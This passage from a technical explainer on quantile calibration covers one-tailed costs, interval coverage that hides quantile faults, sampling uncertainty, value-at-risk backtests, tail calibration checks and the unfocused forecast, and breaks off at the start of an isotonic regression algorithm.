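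In *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, Pernot (2022) calls underestimated uncertainty "potentially dangerous" and overestimated uncertainty "wasteful". For someone whose decisions depend on only one tail of the forecast, those labels apply only to that tail.

The grocer who orders strawberries up to the predicted 0.9-quantile relies on the upper tail of the forecast. If the quantile is too low, the shop runs out on more than one day in ten, and if it is too high, more fruit rots. The model's predictions about very slow days don't affect the order. Suppose the grocer also gets a discount from a farm for promising in advance to buy a minimum amount each day. The natural amount to promise is a lower quantile, such as the 0.1-quantile. If it is too low, the grocer gives up part of the discount, and if it is too high, the grocer has to buy more than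 the shop can sell on more than one day in ten. If a model's forecasts are all too low, the grocer therefore loses sales by ordering too little and loses part of the discount by promising too little.

In the normal example, ordering half a standard deviation too little raises the expected pinball loss at level 0.9 by 15%, from 0.176 to 0.202, and ordering half a standard deviation too much raises it by 10%, to 0.193. The difference is smaller than the nine-to-one ratio between the costs of unmet demand and leftover fruit might suggest. An order at the 0.9-quantile already leaves fruit over on nine days out of ten, so every extra kilogram adds to the waste on nearly all days. At the 0.1-quantile, with the costs reversed, ordering too much by the same amount raises the expected loss by 15%.

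Averages like these don't show how the losses are spread across days. The grocer runs out on 21.7% of days with the order that is too small and on 3.7% with the order that is too large. For a business that can survive spoiled fruit but not angry customers, the small order is much worse than the expected losses imply. A fixed cost per missing unit is also a poor description of the stakes for a hospital or a power grid, where a shortage can do lasting harm.

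### Two ways for both quantiles to be too low

When a lower quantile and the corresponding upper quantile are both too low, the likely cause is a downward shift large enough to outweigh any error in the spread. With normal forecasts of normal outcomes, the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles are both too low only if m is below −1.28 × |1 − s|, where m is the error in the forecast mean, measured in standard deviations of the outcome, and s is the ratio of the forecast standard deviation to the correct one. A shift of −0.26 is enough when the forecasts are 20% too narrow. When they have half the correct standard deviation, the shift must be below about −0.64, because the narrowness raises the lower quantile.

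Forecasts that don't account for skewness can show the same two errors without any downward shift. A distribution is skewed to the right when its upper tail stretches much further than its lower one, as with repair bills or the length of hospital stays. Suppose outcomes follow an exponential distribution, with mean and standard deviation both equal to 1. The outcomes are never negative, and most are small but a few are large. If every forecast is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the forecasts get both the average and the spread right.

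| Nominal level | Predicted quantile | True quantile | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.28 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.632 |
| 0.9 | 2.28 | 2.30 | 0.898 |
| 0.95 | 2.64 | 3.00 | 0.929 |
| 0.99 | 3.33 | 4.61 | 0.964 |

No outcome falls below the predicted 0.1-quantile, which is negative, and 3.6% of outcomes exceed the predicted 0.99-quantile, when only 1% should. Both quantiles are too low, as they would be after a downward shift. But a downward shift puts the whole curve below the diagonal, so the predicted median is also too low. With the exponential outcomes, the curve is below the diagonal up to a level of about 0.23, above it from there to about 0.89, and below it again at higher levels. The predicted median is too high because the symmetric forecast puts its median at the mean, and a few large outcomes pull the mean of a right-skewed distribution above its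 median.

If forecasts are only shifted, adding the same constant to every quantile corrects them. For the exponential outcomes, correcting the 0.99-quantile takes a constant of 1.28, but adding 1.28 to the predicted median would put about 90% of outcomes below it instead of half. These forecasts need a different shape, with the lower quantiles closer to the median and the highest ones further away.

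In this example, the conclusions also depend heavily on which levels are checked. At 0.9 the observed frequency is 0.898, which would look fine even with as much data as one could realistically collect. A study that reported only the 0.1-, 0.5- and 0.9-quantiles would show a lower tail that is far too cautious, a median that is too high and a good upper quantile. It would miss the error above the 0.9 level, which is serious for someone who has to plan for large outcomes.

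Heavy tails can hide in much the same way. Pernot cites a study of errors in computational chemistry, which found that most error distributions have a single peak, varying degrees of asymmetry and heavier tails than a normal distribution. To test validation methods, Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, constructs a dataset whose errors follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a symmetric distribution with heavy tails, scaled so that the stated standard deviations are correct. The dataset passes the checks that compare only variances. But if we turn those standard deviations into normal quantiles, the formula for the t distribution gives these frequencies:

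| Nominal level | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0.072 | 0.500 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.994 |

Between levels 0.1 and 0.9, the curve looks like one produced by forecasts that are too wide. At 0.975 the quantile is almost exactly right, so the 95% interval would pass a test of its coverage. Beyond that level the forecasts are too narrow, and outcomes exceed the 0.999-quantile six times as often as they should. Narrowing the forecasts to correct the visible part of the curve would make the extreme quantiles worse. A curve can therefore depart from the diagonal because the stated standard deviations are wrong, or because they are right but the normal shape is wrong. This ambiguity is always present when quantiles are calculated from a mean and a standard deviation, and checking levels well into the tails helps to resolve it.

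### Faults that interval coverage misses

Many evaluations report only the coverage of central intervals, which doesn't change when a fault lowers the observed frequencies at both ends of an interval by the same amount. A shift alone doesn't lower them by exactly the same amount, but it comes very close when the forecasts are also slightly too wide. For example, let the outcomes be standard normal again, and let m = −0.57 and s = 1.16.

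| Central interval | Observed frequency at its lower end | Observed frequency at its upper end | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (levels 0.4 and 0.6) | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.197 |
| 40% (levels 0.3 and 0.7) | 0.119 | 0.515 | 0.396 |
| 60% (levels 0.2 and 0.8) | 0.061 | 0.658 | 0.597 |
| 80% (levels 0.1 and 0.9) | 0.020 | 0.820 | 0.800 |

Every predicted quantile in the table is too low, although all four intervals have almost perfect coverage. Only 2% of outcomes fall below the 0.1-quantile, 28% fall below the predicted median, and 18% exceed the 0.9-quantile. CCE, the average shortfall across the intervals, is 0.002, and a plot of interval coverage would follow the diagonal. PCE, which measures each level separately, is 0.16, slightly above the value that Adler and colleagues associate with poor calibration.

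The numbers in this example were chosen deliberately, but a modeller could arrive at similar ones by accident. With m = −0.57 and the correct standard deviation, the 80% interval covers only 73% of outcomes. A modeller who sees only this figure will conclude that the forecasts are overconfident and widen them until the coverage is right, which takes a standard deviation of about 1.16. Widening raises the upper quantile's observed frequency from 0.762 to 0.820, which is better but still too low. It also moves the lower quantile, which was already too low, further down, so its observed frequency falls from 0.032 to 0.020. If the modeller had checked the median, they would have seen that the forecasts needed to move up.

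A large PCE with a CCE near zero also occurs in real evaluations. Adler and colleagues tested models on monthly counts of US patent filings. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network, had almost the same PCE, 0.247 and 0.242, but their CCEs were 0.031 and 0.322. ARIMA's intervals had nearly the right coverage on average, while those from N-BEATS covered far too few of the observed counts. Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained model, resembled ARIMA, with a PCE of 0.176 and a CCE of 0.028.

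A shift that moves both ends of the interval in the same direction would explain the ARIMA and Chronos-Bolt figures. But the published figures are averages over 83 series, so the intervals could also be too wide for some series and too narrow for others. The gaps would then cancel in CCE but not in PCE, which uses absolute gaps. The signed gaps for individual series would distinguish between these explanations.

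### An example from electricity demand

*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) forecasts hourly electricity demand with a neural network that predicts seven quantiles, from level 0.05 to 0.95. The network makes each forecast 100 times with random changes to its internal calculations, so that the predicted range widens in unfamiliar conditions, such as a heatwave. A correction fitted to earlier held-out data then adjusts the quantile levels. The main test uses forecasts up to 24 hours ahead for PJM, a power market serving 13 eastern and midwestern US states.

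Before the correction, 4.3% of outcomes fell at or below the predicted 0.05-quantile and 93.8% at or below the 0.95-quantile. Afterwards, the figures were 5.0% and 95.1%. Debnath and Mia call the original fault "tail overconfidence".

The forecasts were overconfident only in the upper tail. Demand exceeded the 0.95-quantile 6.2% of the time instead of 5%, so that quantile was too low. Demand fell below the 0.05-quantile less than 5% of the time, so that quantile was also too low, which means the forecasts were underconfident in the lower tail. If the lower tail had also been overconfident, demand would have fallen below the 0.05-quantile more than 5% of the time.

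The observed frequencies of 4.3% and 93.8% fit the table's cell for a downward shift or missed right skew. If the errors were normal, the inverse of Φ would give a rough estimate of m = −0.09 and s = 0.99, meaning that the forecasts have almost exactly the right spread but sit about a tenth of a standard deviation too low. With only two levels we can't tell such a shift from skewness, and gaps of about one percentage point may partly be noise. But the correction raised both observed frequencies, so it must have moved both quantiles up, which is consistent with either explanation. Widening the interval, as the term "tail overconfidence" suggests, would have pushed the lower quantile's observed frequency further below its nominal level.

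The same paper gives frequencies at all seven levels for two competing models. One is a quantile LSTM, an older type of neural network trained with the pinball loss. The other is a deep ensemble, which combines five separately trained networks.

| Nominal level | Quantile LSTM | Deep ensemble | Bayesian transformer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
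| 25% | 20.1% | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 47.8% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| 90% | 85.9% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

Both competitors' observed frequencies are below the nominal level at every quantile. Debnath and Mia attribute "distributional overconfidence" to the quantile LSTM because its frequencies are all too small, but they also call it "underconfident at all quantiles". The first description is right only about the upper tail and the second only about the lower. They also report mild overconfidence in the tails of the deep ensemble, citing its observed frequency of 4.2% at the 5% level, but that figure is evidence of underconfidence.

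The quantile LSTM is also a real example of how an interval can hide a fault in its quantiles. Its central 50% interval covers 70.3 − 20.1 = 50.2% of outcomes, which looks excellent, but the quantiles at its two ends have gaps of −4.9 and −4.7 percentage points. The fault is slightly more visible in the wider intervals, as the 80% interval covers 78.5% of outcomes and the 90% interval covers 88.1%.

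Seven levels can show more than that the forecasts are too low. A pure shift of normal forecasts would give the same m from every pair of opposite levels. For the quantile LSTM, the median gives −0.06, the 25% and 75% levels give −0.15, the 10% and 90% levels −0.19, and the 5% and 95% levels −0.26. m becomes more negative towards the tails, as it would if the forecasts were shifted slightly and also missed some right skew. This explanation is a guess from seven numbers. A model that is well centred at most hours and much too low at a few could produce a similar pattern, and only separate curves for different hours and seasons would distinguish the two explanations.

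The upper tail matters most to a grid operator. Debnath and Mia propose that operators set their reserves, the spare generating capacity they keep ready, from the predicted 0.90- or 0.95-quantile of demand instead of adding a fixed percentage to the forecast. In heatwaves, their model's 0.9-quantile for PJM was on average 8.3% above its median, while a margin based on error statistics from normal conditions would have been 5.1%. At a median of 150 gigawatts, the difference is 4.8 gigawatts of capacity.

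Operators can rely on such a margin only if the upper quantile is right. If the 0.95-quantile is correct, demand exceeds the planned capacity in about 438 of the 8,760 hours in a year. With the uncorrected Bayesian transformer, it would do so in about 543 hours, and with the quantile LSTM in about 771. The lower quantiles err on the safe side. When demand is very low, wind farms and nuclear plants may produce more than anyone can use. An operator preparing for this would expect demand to fall below the quantile LSTM's 0.05-quantile in 438 hours a year, but it would do so in only about 272. Preparing for the extra hours also costs money, but it doesn't cause power cuts.

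## How large must a departure from the diagonal be before it counts?

In the electricity study, the uncorrected 0.95-quantiles had an observed frequency of 93.8%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. Quantiles that were exactly right would also show gaps, because the observed frequency comes from a finite number of outcomes. Whether 1.2 points is a lot depends on how many outcomes there were and how closely they were related.

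In the simplest case, the predicted quantile is correct and the outcomes are independent. Each outcome then has probability τ of falling at or below the quantile, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the observed frequency, which measures its typical distance from τ, is

√(τ(1 − τ)/n).

| Number of outcomes | Level 0.01 or 0.99 | Level 0.1 or 0.9 | Level 0.5 |
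|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors about 5% of the time. With 100 outcomes, an observed frequency from 4% to 16% is therefore compatible with a correct 0.1-quantile. With 1,000 outcomes, the range is about 8% to 12%. The electricity gap equals two standard errors if it was measured on about 1,300 independent outcomes.

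The two-standard-error rule becomes unreliable when only a few outcomes should fall beyond the quantile, but we can use binomial probabilities directly. The grocer's demand exceeded the 0.9-quantile on three days out of ten. If the model were perfect, demand would exceed it on three or more days out of ten about 7% of the time. Pernot uses a corrected binomial interval for the same reason, and calculates that at least 150 points are needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing a coverage of 99% from a stated 95%. In one of the chemistry datasets, with 99 molecules, the 95% intervals covered 92% of the reference values, which is not significantly different from 95%.

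With a large sample, a departure can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With a million independent outcomes, an observed frequency of 0.101 at level 0.1 is more than three standard errors from 0.1, but hardly any user would care about a difference of 0.001.

### Bands for one level and for the whole curve

The points on a calibration curve move together, because an outcome that counts at one level also counts at every higher level. For two levels σ < τ, the correlation between the observed frequencies of a perfect forecaster is

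√(σ(1 − τ) / (τ(1 − σ))),

which is 0.82 for levels 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.11 for levels 0.1 and 0.9.

The sizes of the gaps matter more than the number of points on one side of the diagonal, because the points are not independent. If they were, all nine points from 0.1 to 0.9 would fall on the same side by chance once in 256 times. For a perfect forecaster with plenty of data, this happens about one time in five. (The ten equal bins of PIT values are interchangeable, so by symmetry the number of points below the diagonal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9.) The two competitors in the electricity study were below the diagonal at all seven levels, which is much weaker evidence than seven separate findings would be.

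A *single-level band* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the diagonal. It suits an analyst who chose one level to check in advance. An analyst who checks nine levels will find at least one point outside its band roughly a quarter of the time, even if the forecasts are perfect.

A *whole-curve band* has a 95% probability of containing a perfect forecaster's entire curve. The standard one comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and, for n outcomes, extends about 1.36/√n on either side of the diagonal at every level. With 100 outcomes, the whole-curve band is ±0.136, while the single-level bands are ±0.098 at the median and ±0.059 at level 0.1.

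The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band has constant width, so it can miss serious departures near the ends of the curve. If none of 100 outcomes falls below the predicted 0.1-quantile, the gap of −0.1 is inside the band, even though a correct quantile would produce this result only about three times in 100,000. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) computes separate upper and lower limits at each of a chosen set of levels, so that a perfect forecaster's curve stays within all of them with the desired probability. These limits can be narrower near the ends, where the curve varies less.

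### Why small samples look miscalibrated

PCE averages absolute gaps, so chance gaps above and below the diagonal don't cancel. If the gap at one level is approximately normal, its expected absolute size is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard errors. Averaging this over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 gives an expected PCE of about 0.34/√n for a perfect forecaster with n independent outcomes. This is 0.067 for 25 outcomes, 0.034 for 100 and 0.011 for 1,000.

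Adler and colleagues treat a PCE below 0.05 as a sign of good calibration, but with fewer than about 45 outcomes, even perfectly calibrated forecasts have an expected PCE above 0.05. The grocer's PCE was 0.1 over three levels and ten days. A perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.09 over the same levels and number of days, so the grocer has learned almost nothing about the model's calibration.

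Averaging PCE over many short series doesn't remove the problem, because chance pushes every value upwards. On a benchmark with 500 series of 25 outcomes each, a perfect model would have an average PCE of about 0.067. For the same reason, it is unfair to compare one model's PCE on 50 outcomes with another's on 5,000.

To estimate how large a PCE can arise by chance, one can draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, treat them as PIT values, compute their PCE, and repeat this a few thousand times. An actual PCE is evidence of miscalibration if it exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated ones. Pernot uses a quicker rule, which limits the area between the curve and the diagonal to half the area of the 95% single-level band. For a perfect forecaster, the expected area is about 40% of that limit. A curve that exceeds the limit must leave the band somewhere, but a curve can also leave the band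 at one level and stay within the limit.

Squared gaps are easier to correct because a perfect forecaster's expected squared gap is exactly τ(1 − τ)/n when the outcomes are independent, so one can subtract it. CCE needs no such correction because it keeps the signs of the gaps, and chance raises it as often as it lowers it.

### Overlapping forecasts and related series

All these numbers assume that outcomes are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose that every evening the grocer forecasts total demand for the next seven days. Consecutive totals share six days, so one very busy Saturday can push seven totals above their predicted medians.

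Let ρ_k be the correlation between "at or below the quantile" on one evening and the same event k evenings later. For long series, the variance of the observed frequency grows by the factor

1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …),

and dividing n by this factor gives the *effective sample size*. If daily demand varies independently and normally around a known mean, the factor for the seven-day median is 5.2. A year of 364 forecasts is then worth about 70 independent ones. The standard error is 0.060 instead of the 0.026 that the simple formula gives.

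Correlation between series reduces the effective sample size in a similar way. Fifty shops over 200 days provide 10,000 outcomes, but the shops share the same weather and holidays. If the correlation between any two shops on the same day is only 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the effective sample size is about 1,700. Adding shops helps less and less, because each day is worth no more than ten independent outcomes, however many shops there are.

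These correlations are unknown in practice, and *block resampling* avoids estimating them one by one. The analyst cuts the record into overlapping runs of consecutive days, draws runs at random until they make up a new record of the original length, recomputes the curve, and repeats. The spread of the recomputed curves shows the uncertainty. Because each run keeps neighbouring days together, it preserves most of their dependence. For the fifty shops, each drawn day must include all fifty outcomes.

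The blocks must be long enough to contain the dependence but short enough that the record holds many of them. In *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023) found in simulations that blocks of about 10 worked well with thousands of daily observations and blocks of about 4 with hundreds of monthly ones. Changing the length made little difference to their results. Resampling can't help much if the record covers only one winter or one financial crisis.

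### Counting violations, and checking when they happen

Finance has the most developed tests for single quantiles, because banking rules depend on them. A bank's 1% *value-at-risk* is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days, or the 0.01-quantile of profit with the sign reversed. A day with a larger loss is a *violation*. Under the rules Campbell (2005) describes in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, a bank's capital requirement starts to rise with the fifth violation in 250 trading days.

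Paul Kupiec's test from 1995 asks whether the number of violations fits the nominal level. With x violations in n days and an observed rate π̂ = x/n, the statistic is

LR = 2[x log(π̂/τ) + (n − x) log((1 − π̂)/(1 − τ))].

The likelihood-ratio statistic, LR, compares how probable the record is at the observed violation rate, π̂, with how probable it is at the stated rate. For 7 violations of a 1% quantile in 250 days, π̂ is 0.028. LR is twice the sum of 7 × log 2.8 = 7.21 and 243 × log(0.972/0.99) = −4.46, which is 5.50. If the quantile is right and violations are independent, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). It would then exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the test rejects the quantile at the 5% level. With six violations, LR would be 3.56 and the quantile would not be rejected.

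The chi-squared approximation is rough when so few violations are expected. In a year with no violations, the formula contains the logarithm of zero, and Campbell notes that such a year is not a remote possibility. A perfect 1% quantile produces one about 8% of the time. If we count the undefined term as zero, the statistic is 5.03 and the test rejects. The test also rejects when there are seven or more violations, which has a probability of 1.4%, so the actual false alarm rate is about 9.5%.

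The test also misses serious faults. Campbell cites Kupiec's calculation that a year of data gives only a 65% chance of catching a bank that reports its 3% value-at-risk as its 1% value-at-risk. With normally distributed returns, such a bank would hold about 20% too little capital. Two years of data raise the chance to roughly 90%, but the bank then goes unchecked for longer.

Counting violations also ignores their timing. Campbell argues that four violations in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly, although only the eight would raise the capital requirement. In 1998 Peter Christoffersen proposed a test that compares the rate of violations on days after a violation with the rate on all other days. Suppose four violations in 250 days fall on consecutive days in the middle of the year. Kupiec's statistic is 0.77, well below the threshold of 3.84. But three of the four days after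 a violation brought another one, compared with 1 of the other 245 days. The likelihood ratio statistic for two separate rates against a single rate is 23.5, far above the same threshold. Christoffersen's joint test checks the count and the timing together. Its statistic has two degrees of freedom (*CAESar*, 2024), so its threshold is 5.99.

Christoffersen's test compares each day only with the day before, so it can miss violations that come every second or third day during a turbulent month. The *dynamic quantile test* of Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli uses several past days. It assigns each day 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, subtracts τ, and regresses the result on a constant, the violations of the previous few days and usually the predicted quantile. If the quantiles are right, all the coefficients should be close to zero. With four past days and the predicted quantile, there are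 six coefficients, and the threshold for the test statistic is 12.59.

*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) tested value-at-risk forecasts on 572 days. For one model at the 1% level, the dynamic quantile test rejected the forecasts (p = 0.017), but Christoffersen's joint test did not (p = 0.137). In the paper's simulations, Christoffersen's test detected moderate clustering at that level only 42.6% of the time.

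A forecast can fail a timing test even if its total number of violations is exactly right. The long-run forecaster gives the same quantile every day, so violations will cluster whenever the market is turbulent. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) therefore recommends only the count test for forecasts of a long-run quantile, and keeps the timing tests for forecasts that are supposed to respond to current conditions. Aich, Aich and Jain (2025) found for financial returns in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* that good interval coverage is no substitute for testing each tail.

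The timing tests are invalid for forecasts several days ahead, because violations of even perfect ten-day forecasts cluster when the ten-day periods overlap. Testing three quantile levels at ten horizons also takes 30 tests, and at the 5% significance level a perfect forecaster would fail 1.5 of them on average.

Fosten and colleagues combine everything into one test. For each level and horizon, they fit a quantile regression of the outcome on the predicted quantile:

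τ-quantile of the outcome = a + b × predicted quantile.

A forecast that needs no correction has a = 0 and b = 1. The test statistic is the number of observations times the sum of squared deviations from these values over all levels and horizons. Block resampling of forecasts and outcomes shows how large the statistic could be by chance. If the test rejects, the largest terms suggest which horizons and levels to repair, though a term can also be large because its coefficient is poorly estimated. A forecast whose quantiles are too high on some days and too low on others can have the right observed frequencies, and so a good calibration curve, but still fail the test because b differs from 1.

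### Beyond the outermost quantiles

The further out a quantile lies, the fewer outcomes fall beyond it, and the harder it is to check. For a correct 0.99-quantile, we expect 2.5 exceedances in 250 outcomes, with a standard error of 1.6. Estimating the exceedance rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 exceedances, which requires about 10,000 independent outcomes at level 0.99 and 100,000 at level 0.999. Even seeing no exceedances means little in a small sample, because the chance of seeing none beyond a correct 0.99-quantile stays above 5% until there are 299 outcomes.

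Comparing the losses of two models doesn't get around this shortage. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) found that two popular tests for such comparisons had little power against models that underestimate risk at the 1% and 2.5% levels.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, start from a threshold in the units of the data, such as 15 millimetres of rain in a day, and check two things. The first is the *occurrence ratio*,

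(number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t).

If the forecast probabilities of more than 15 millimetres of rain add up to 50 days and it rains that much on 80, the ratio of observed to expected days is 1.6, so the forecasts underestimated how often heavy rain occurs.

The second check is about severity. Looking at the ordinary PIT on the wettest days would be unfair, because even perfect forecasts have high PIT values on days that someone picked for their high outcomes. Allen and colleagues instead use the forecast distribution given that the threshold has been passed. For each outcome y above t they compute the *excess PIT*,

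(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Suppose a forecast gave a 4% probability of more than 15 millimetres of rain and a 1% probability of more than 22, and 22 millimetres fell. The excess PIT is (0.99 − 0.96)/0.04 = 0.75. If the forecast tails have the right shape, excess PIT values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that extreme events, once they happen, are worse than forecast.

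Neither check can replace the other. A forecaster who doubles every probability beyond the threshold gets the severity right and the occurrence ratio wrong. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster who has the right range of distributions but issues them on the wrong days. The occurrence ratio is then right, but the largest outcomes tend to come when the forecaster expected something much smaller. One can check both aspects at once by plotting, for each u, the number of excess PIT values up to u divided by the expected number of exceedances. When the threshold is below every outcome, this plot is the ordinary calibration curve.

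Calibrated tails and a good ordinary curve do not guarantee each other, even when the curve is perfect. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) constructs forecasts whose pooled PIT is exactly uniform and whose exceedance probabilities are right for each type of case, but whose predicted severity above the threshold is wrong. This is possible because the threshold falls at different quantile levels in different forecasts, so errors above it in some forecasts can cancel errors below it in others.

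Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They statistically corrected the raw weather forecasts using either a logistic distribution or a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows heavier tails. The logistic version scored about 1% better on the CRPS and would have passed the usual checks for reliability, but its tails were much too light. The extreme value version looked calibrated overall and in the tails.

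The formal tests gave mixed results for the extreme value version. At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, the severity test gave p-values of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83, and the occurrence test gave 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04. Both tests assume the forecasts are independent, but one storm can soak many stations, so the small p-values exaggerate the evidence against the forecasts. Only about 0.5% of days exceed 15 millimetres, so the severity test had far less data there than at 5 millimetres, and its p-value of 0.83 is only weak evidence that the forecasts are sound.

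If tail calibration can be measured, models can also be trained to improve it. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to the CRPS that grows with the errors in occurrence and severity above a threshold. They tested it on three-day-ahead wind forecasts for 124 UK weather stations, using a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceed. Ordinary training left the tails miscalibrated in a simple statistical model and in two kinds of neural network, so greater flexibility alone did not solve the problem.

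For the simple model, one setting of the penalty reduced tail miscalibration by 65%, but overall miscalibration rose by 187% and the CRPS became 4.8% worse. The 187% is relative to a small initial error, and the penalised forecasts were only slightly too wide. The trade-off probably arises because this model uses a truncated normal distribution, which has too few adjustable parameters to fatten its upper tail without widening the rest of the distribution. In theory, a model that could represent the true distribution would avoid this trade-off, because the true distribution makes the penalty zero.

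Wessel and colleagues also trained the simple model with a version of the CRPS that gives extra weight to values above the threshold. This gentler method did nearly as well in the tail, reducing miscalibration there by 45%. It increased overall miscalibration by 14% and worsened the CRPS by only 0.1%, so it is probably the better choice for a user who cares about ordinary winds as well as storms.

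## What can a curve on the diagonal hide?

A quantile calibration curve pools all the forecasts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient the range in which a drug's effect on their blood pressure should lie. Suppose the ranges are right for 99% of patients over 25 and for none of the younger patients, who make up 4% of the clinic. Overall, the ranges are still right 95% of the time.

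Hamill's three students cancelled one another's errors. A single forecaster can do the same alone, as researchers have also found with pretrained time-series models.

### A forecaster who is never right

In an example that Gneiting and Resin call the *unfocused forecast*, the errors cancel exactly. As in the simulation with the ideal and long-run forecasters, Y = μ + ε, where μ and ε are independent and standard normal, and the forecaster knows μ. But imagine that every day the forecaster also hears a rumour. On half the days, chosen at random, the rumour puts the mean 1.5 higher than μ, and on the others 1.5 lower. The rumours are always false, but the forecaster gives them half the weight:

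F(y) = ½Φ(y − μ) + ½Φ(y − μ − η), with η = 1.5 or −1.5.

Every forecast is then off-centre by 0.75 and has a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1. The observed frequencies are these:

| Nominal level | Days with η = 1.5 | Days with η = −1.5 | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.191 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.773 | 0.227 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.809 | 0.900 |

To see why the last column is exact, let a be the number for which ½Φ(a) + ½Φ(a − 1.5) = τ. On days with η = 1.5, the predicted τ-quantile is μ + a, and the outcome is at or below it with probability Φ(a). On days with η = −1.5, the predicted quantile is μ + a − 1.5, and the probability is Φ(a − 1.5). The average of the two probabilities is τ by the definition of a. This holds at every level, so the whole curve lies on the diagonal.

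Separating the two kinds of day reveals the fault, but only in the individual quantiles. The 80% interval covers exactly 80% of outcomes on both kinds of day, since 0.991 − 0.191 and 0.809 − 0.009 are both 0.8.

A different check on the pooled forecasts does catch this forecaster. On average the forecasts give a probability of 4.5% to outcomes above 3, but only 1.7% of outcomes are that high, so the occurrence ratio is about 0.38. A forecast has *marginal calibration* if the average predicted probability matches the actual frequency at every threshold. Unfortunately, a forecaster can pass this check and the PIT check together and still be wrong every time. Gneiting and Resin prove it with an example that we can translate into low, middle and high demand, where the grocer's model issues each of three forecasts equally often:

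| Forecast (low, middle, high) | True probabilities (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Both the forecasts and the true probabilities average one third for each range. If demand is spread evenly within each range, the PIT is uniform too. At level 0.75, for instance, the three forecasts have observed frequencies of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75, which average 0.75.

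### From average calibration to auto-calibration

Stricter definitions of calibration require the stated probabilities to hold within groups of forecasts. For outcomes that vary continuously, three definitions matter most, from weakest to strongest (the vertical bar means "given"):

- *Average calibration*: P(Y ≤ q_τ) = τ.
- *Calibration given the predicted quantile*: P(Y ≤ q_τ | q_τ) = τ. Among all the days when the grocer's predicted 0.9-quantile is 140 kilograms, demand is at most 140 on 90%, and the same holds for every other predicted value.
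- *Auto-calibration*: P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y. Among all the days with the same predictive distribution, demand follows that distribution.

Auto-calibration implies calibration given the predicted quantile, which implies average calibration. Neither implication holds in reverse. The unfocused forecast, for example, has average calibration at every level but is not calibrated given the predicted quantile.

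The difference between the two stronger definitions is subtler. Suppose the grocer's forecasts for Mondays and Saturdays have the same lower quantiles but different upper ones. Demand falls below the shared 0.1-quantile of 60 kilograms on 5% of Mondays and 15% of Saturdays. Across all days with a predicted 0.1-quantile of 60, the frequency is 10%, so checking that quantile reveals no error. Grouping days by their whole forecast distribution separates Mondays from Saturdays and reveals the error. Gneiting and Resin use the same idea to construct a forecast that passes the quantile check at every level.

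Even auto-calibration doesn't make a forecast useful, since the long-run forecaster is auto-calibrated too. Ruling out such forecasts requires information they don't contain.

Gneiting and Resin prove that average calibration implies calibration given the predicted quantile when the difference between the outcome and the predicted quantile is independent of the predicted quantile. A grocer's forecasts would meet this condition if their errors had the same distribution on quiet and busy days, but errors are often larger on busy days.

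### The quantile reliability diagram

A *quantile reliability diagram* checks calibration given the predicted quantile. For one level τ, it plots the τ-quantile of the outcomes that followed each predicted value against that value. Here is what it would show for the unfocused forecast at level 0.9:

| Predicted 0.9-quantile | Actual 0.9-quantile of the outcomes | Share of outcomes at or below the prediction |
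|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 82% |
| 1.62 | 1.62 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.23 | 97% |

The line is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it at 1.62. High predictions come mostly from days when the rumour pushed the forecast up, so they are too high, and low predictions are too low for the opposite reason.

With real data, few forecasts share exactly the same predicted value. One could sort them into bins, but the picture would depend on the bins. Gneiting and Resin use *isotonic regression* instead, which assumes only that the actual quantile never falls as the predicted one rises. The algorithm is short:

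1. Sort the cases by predicted quantile and let each outcome form its own group.
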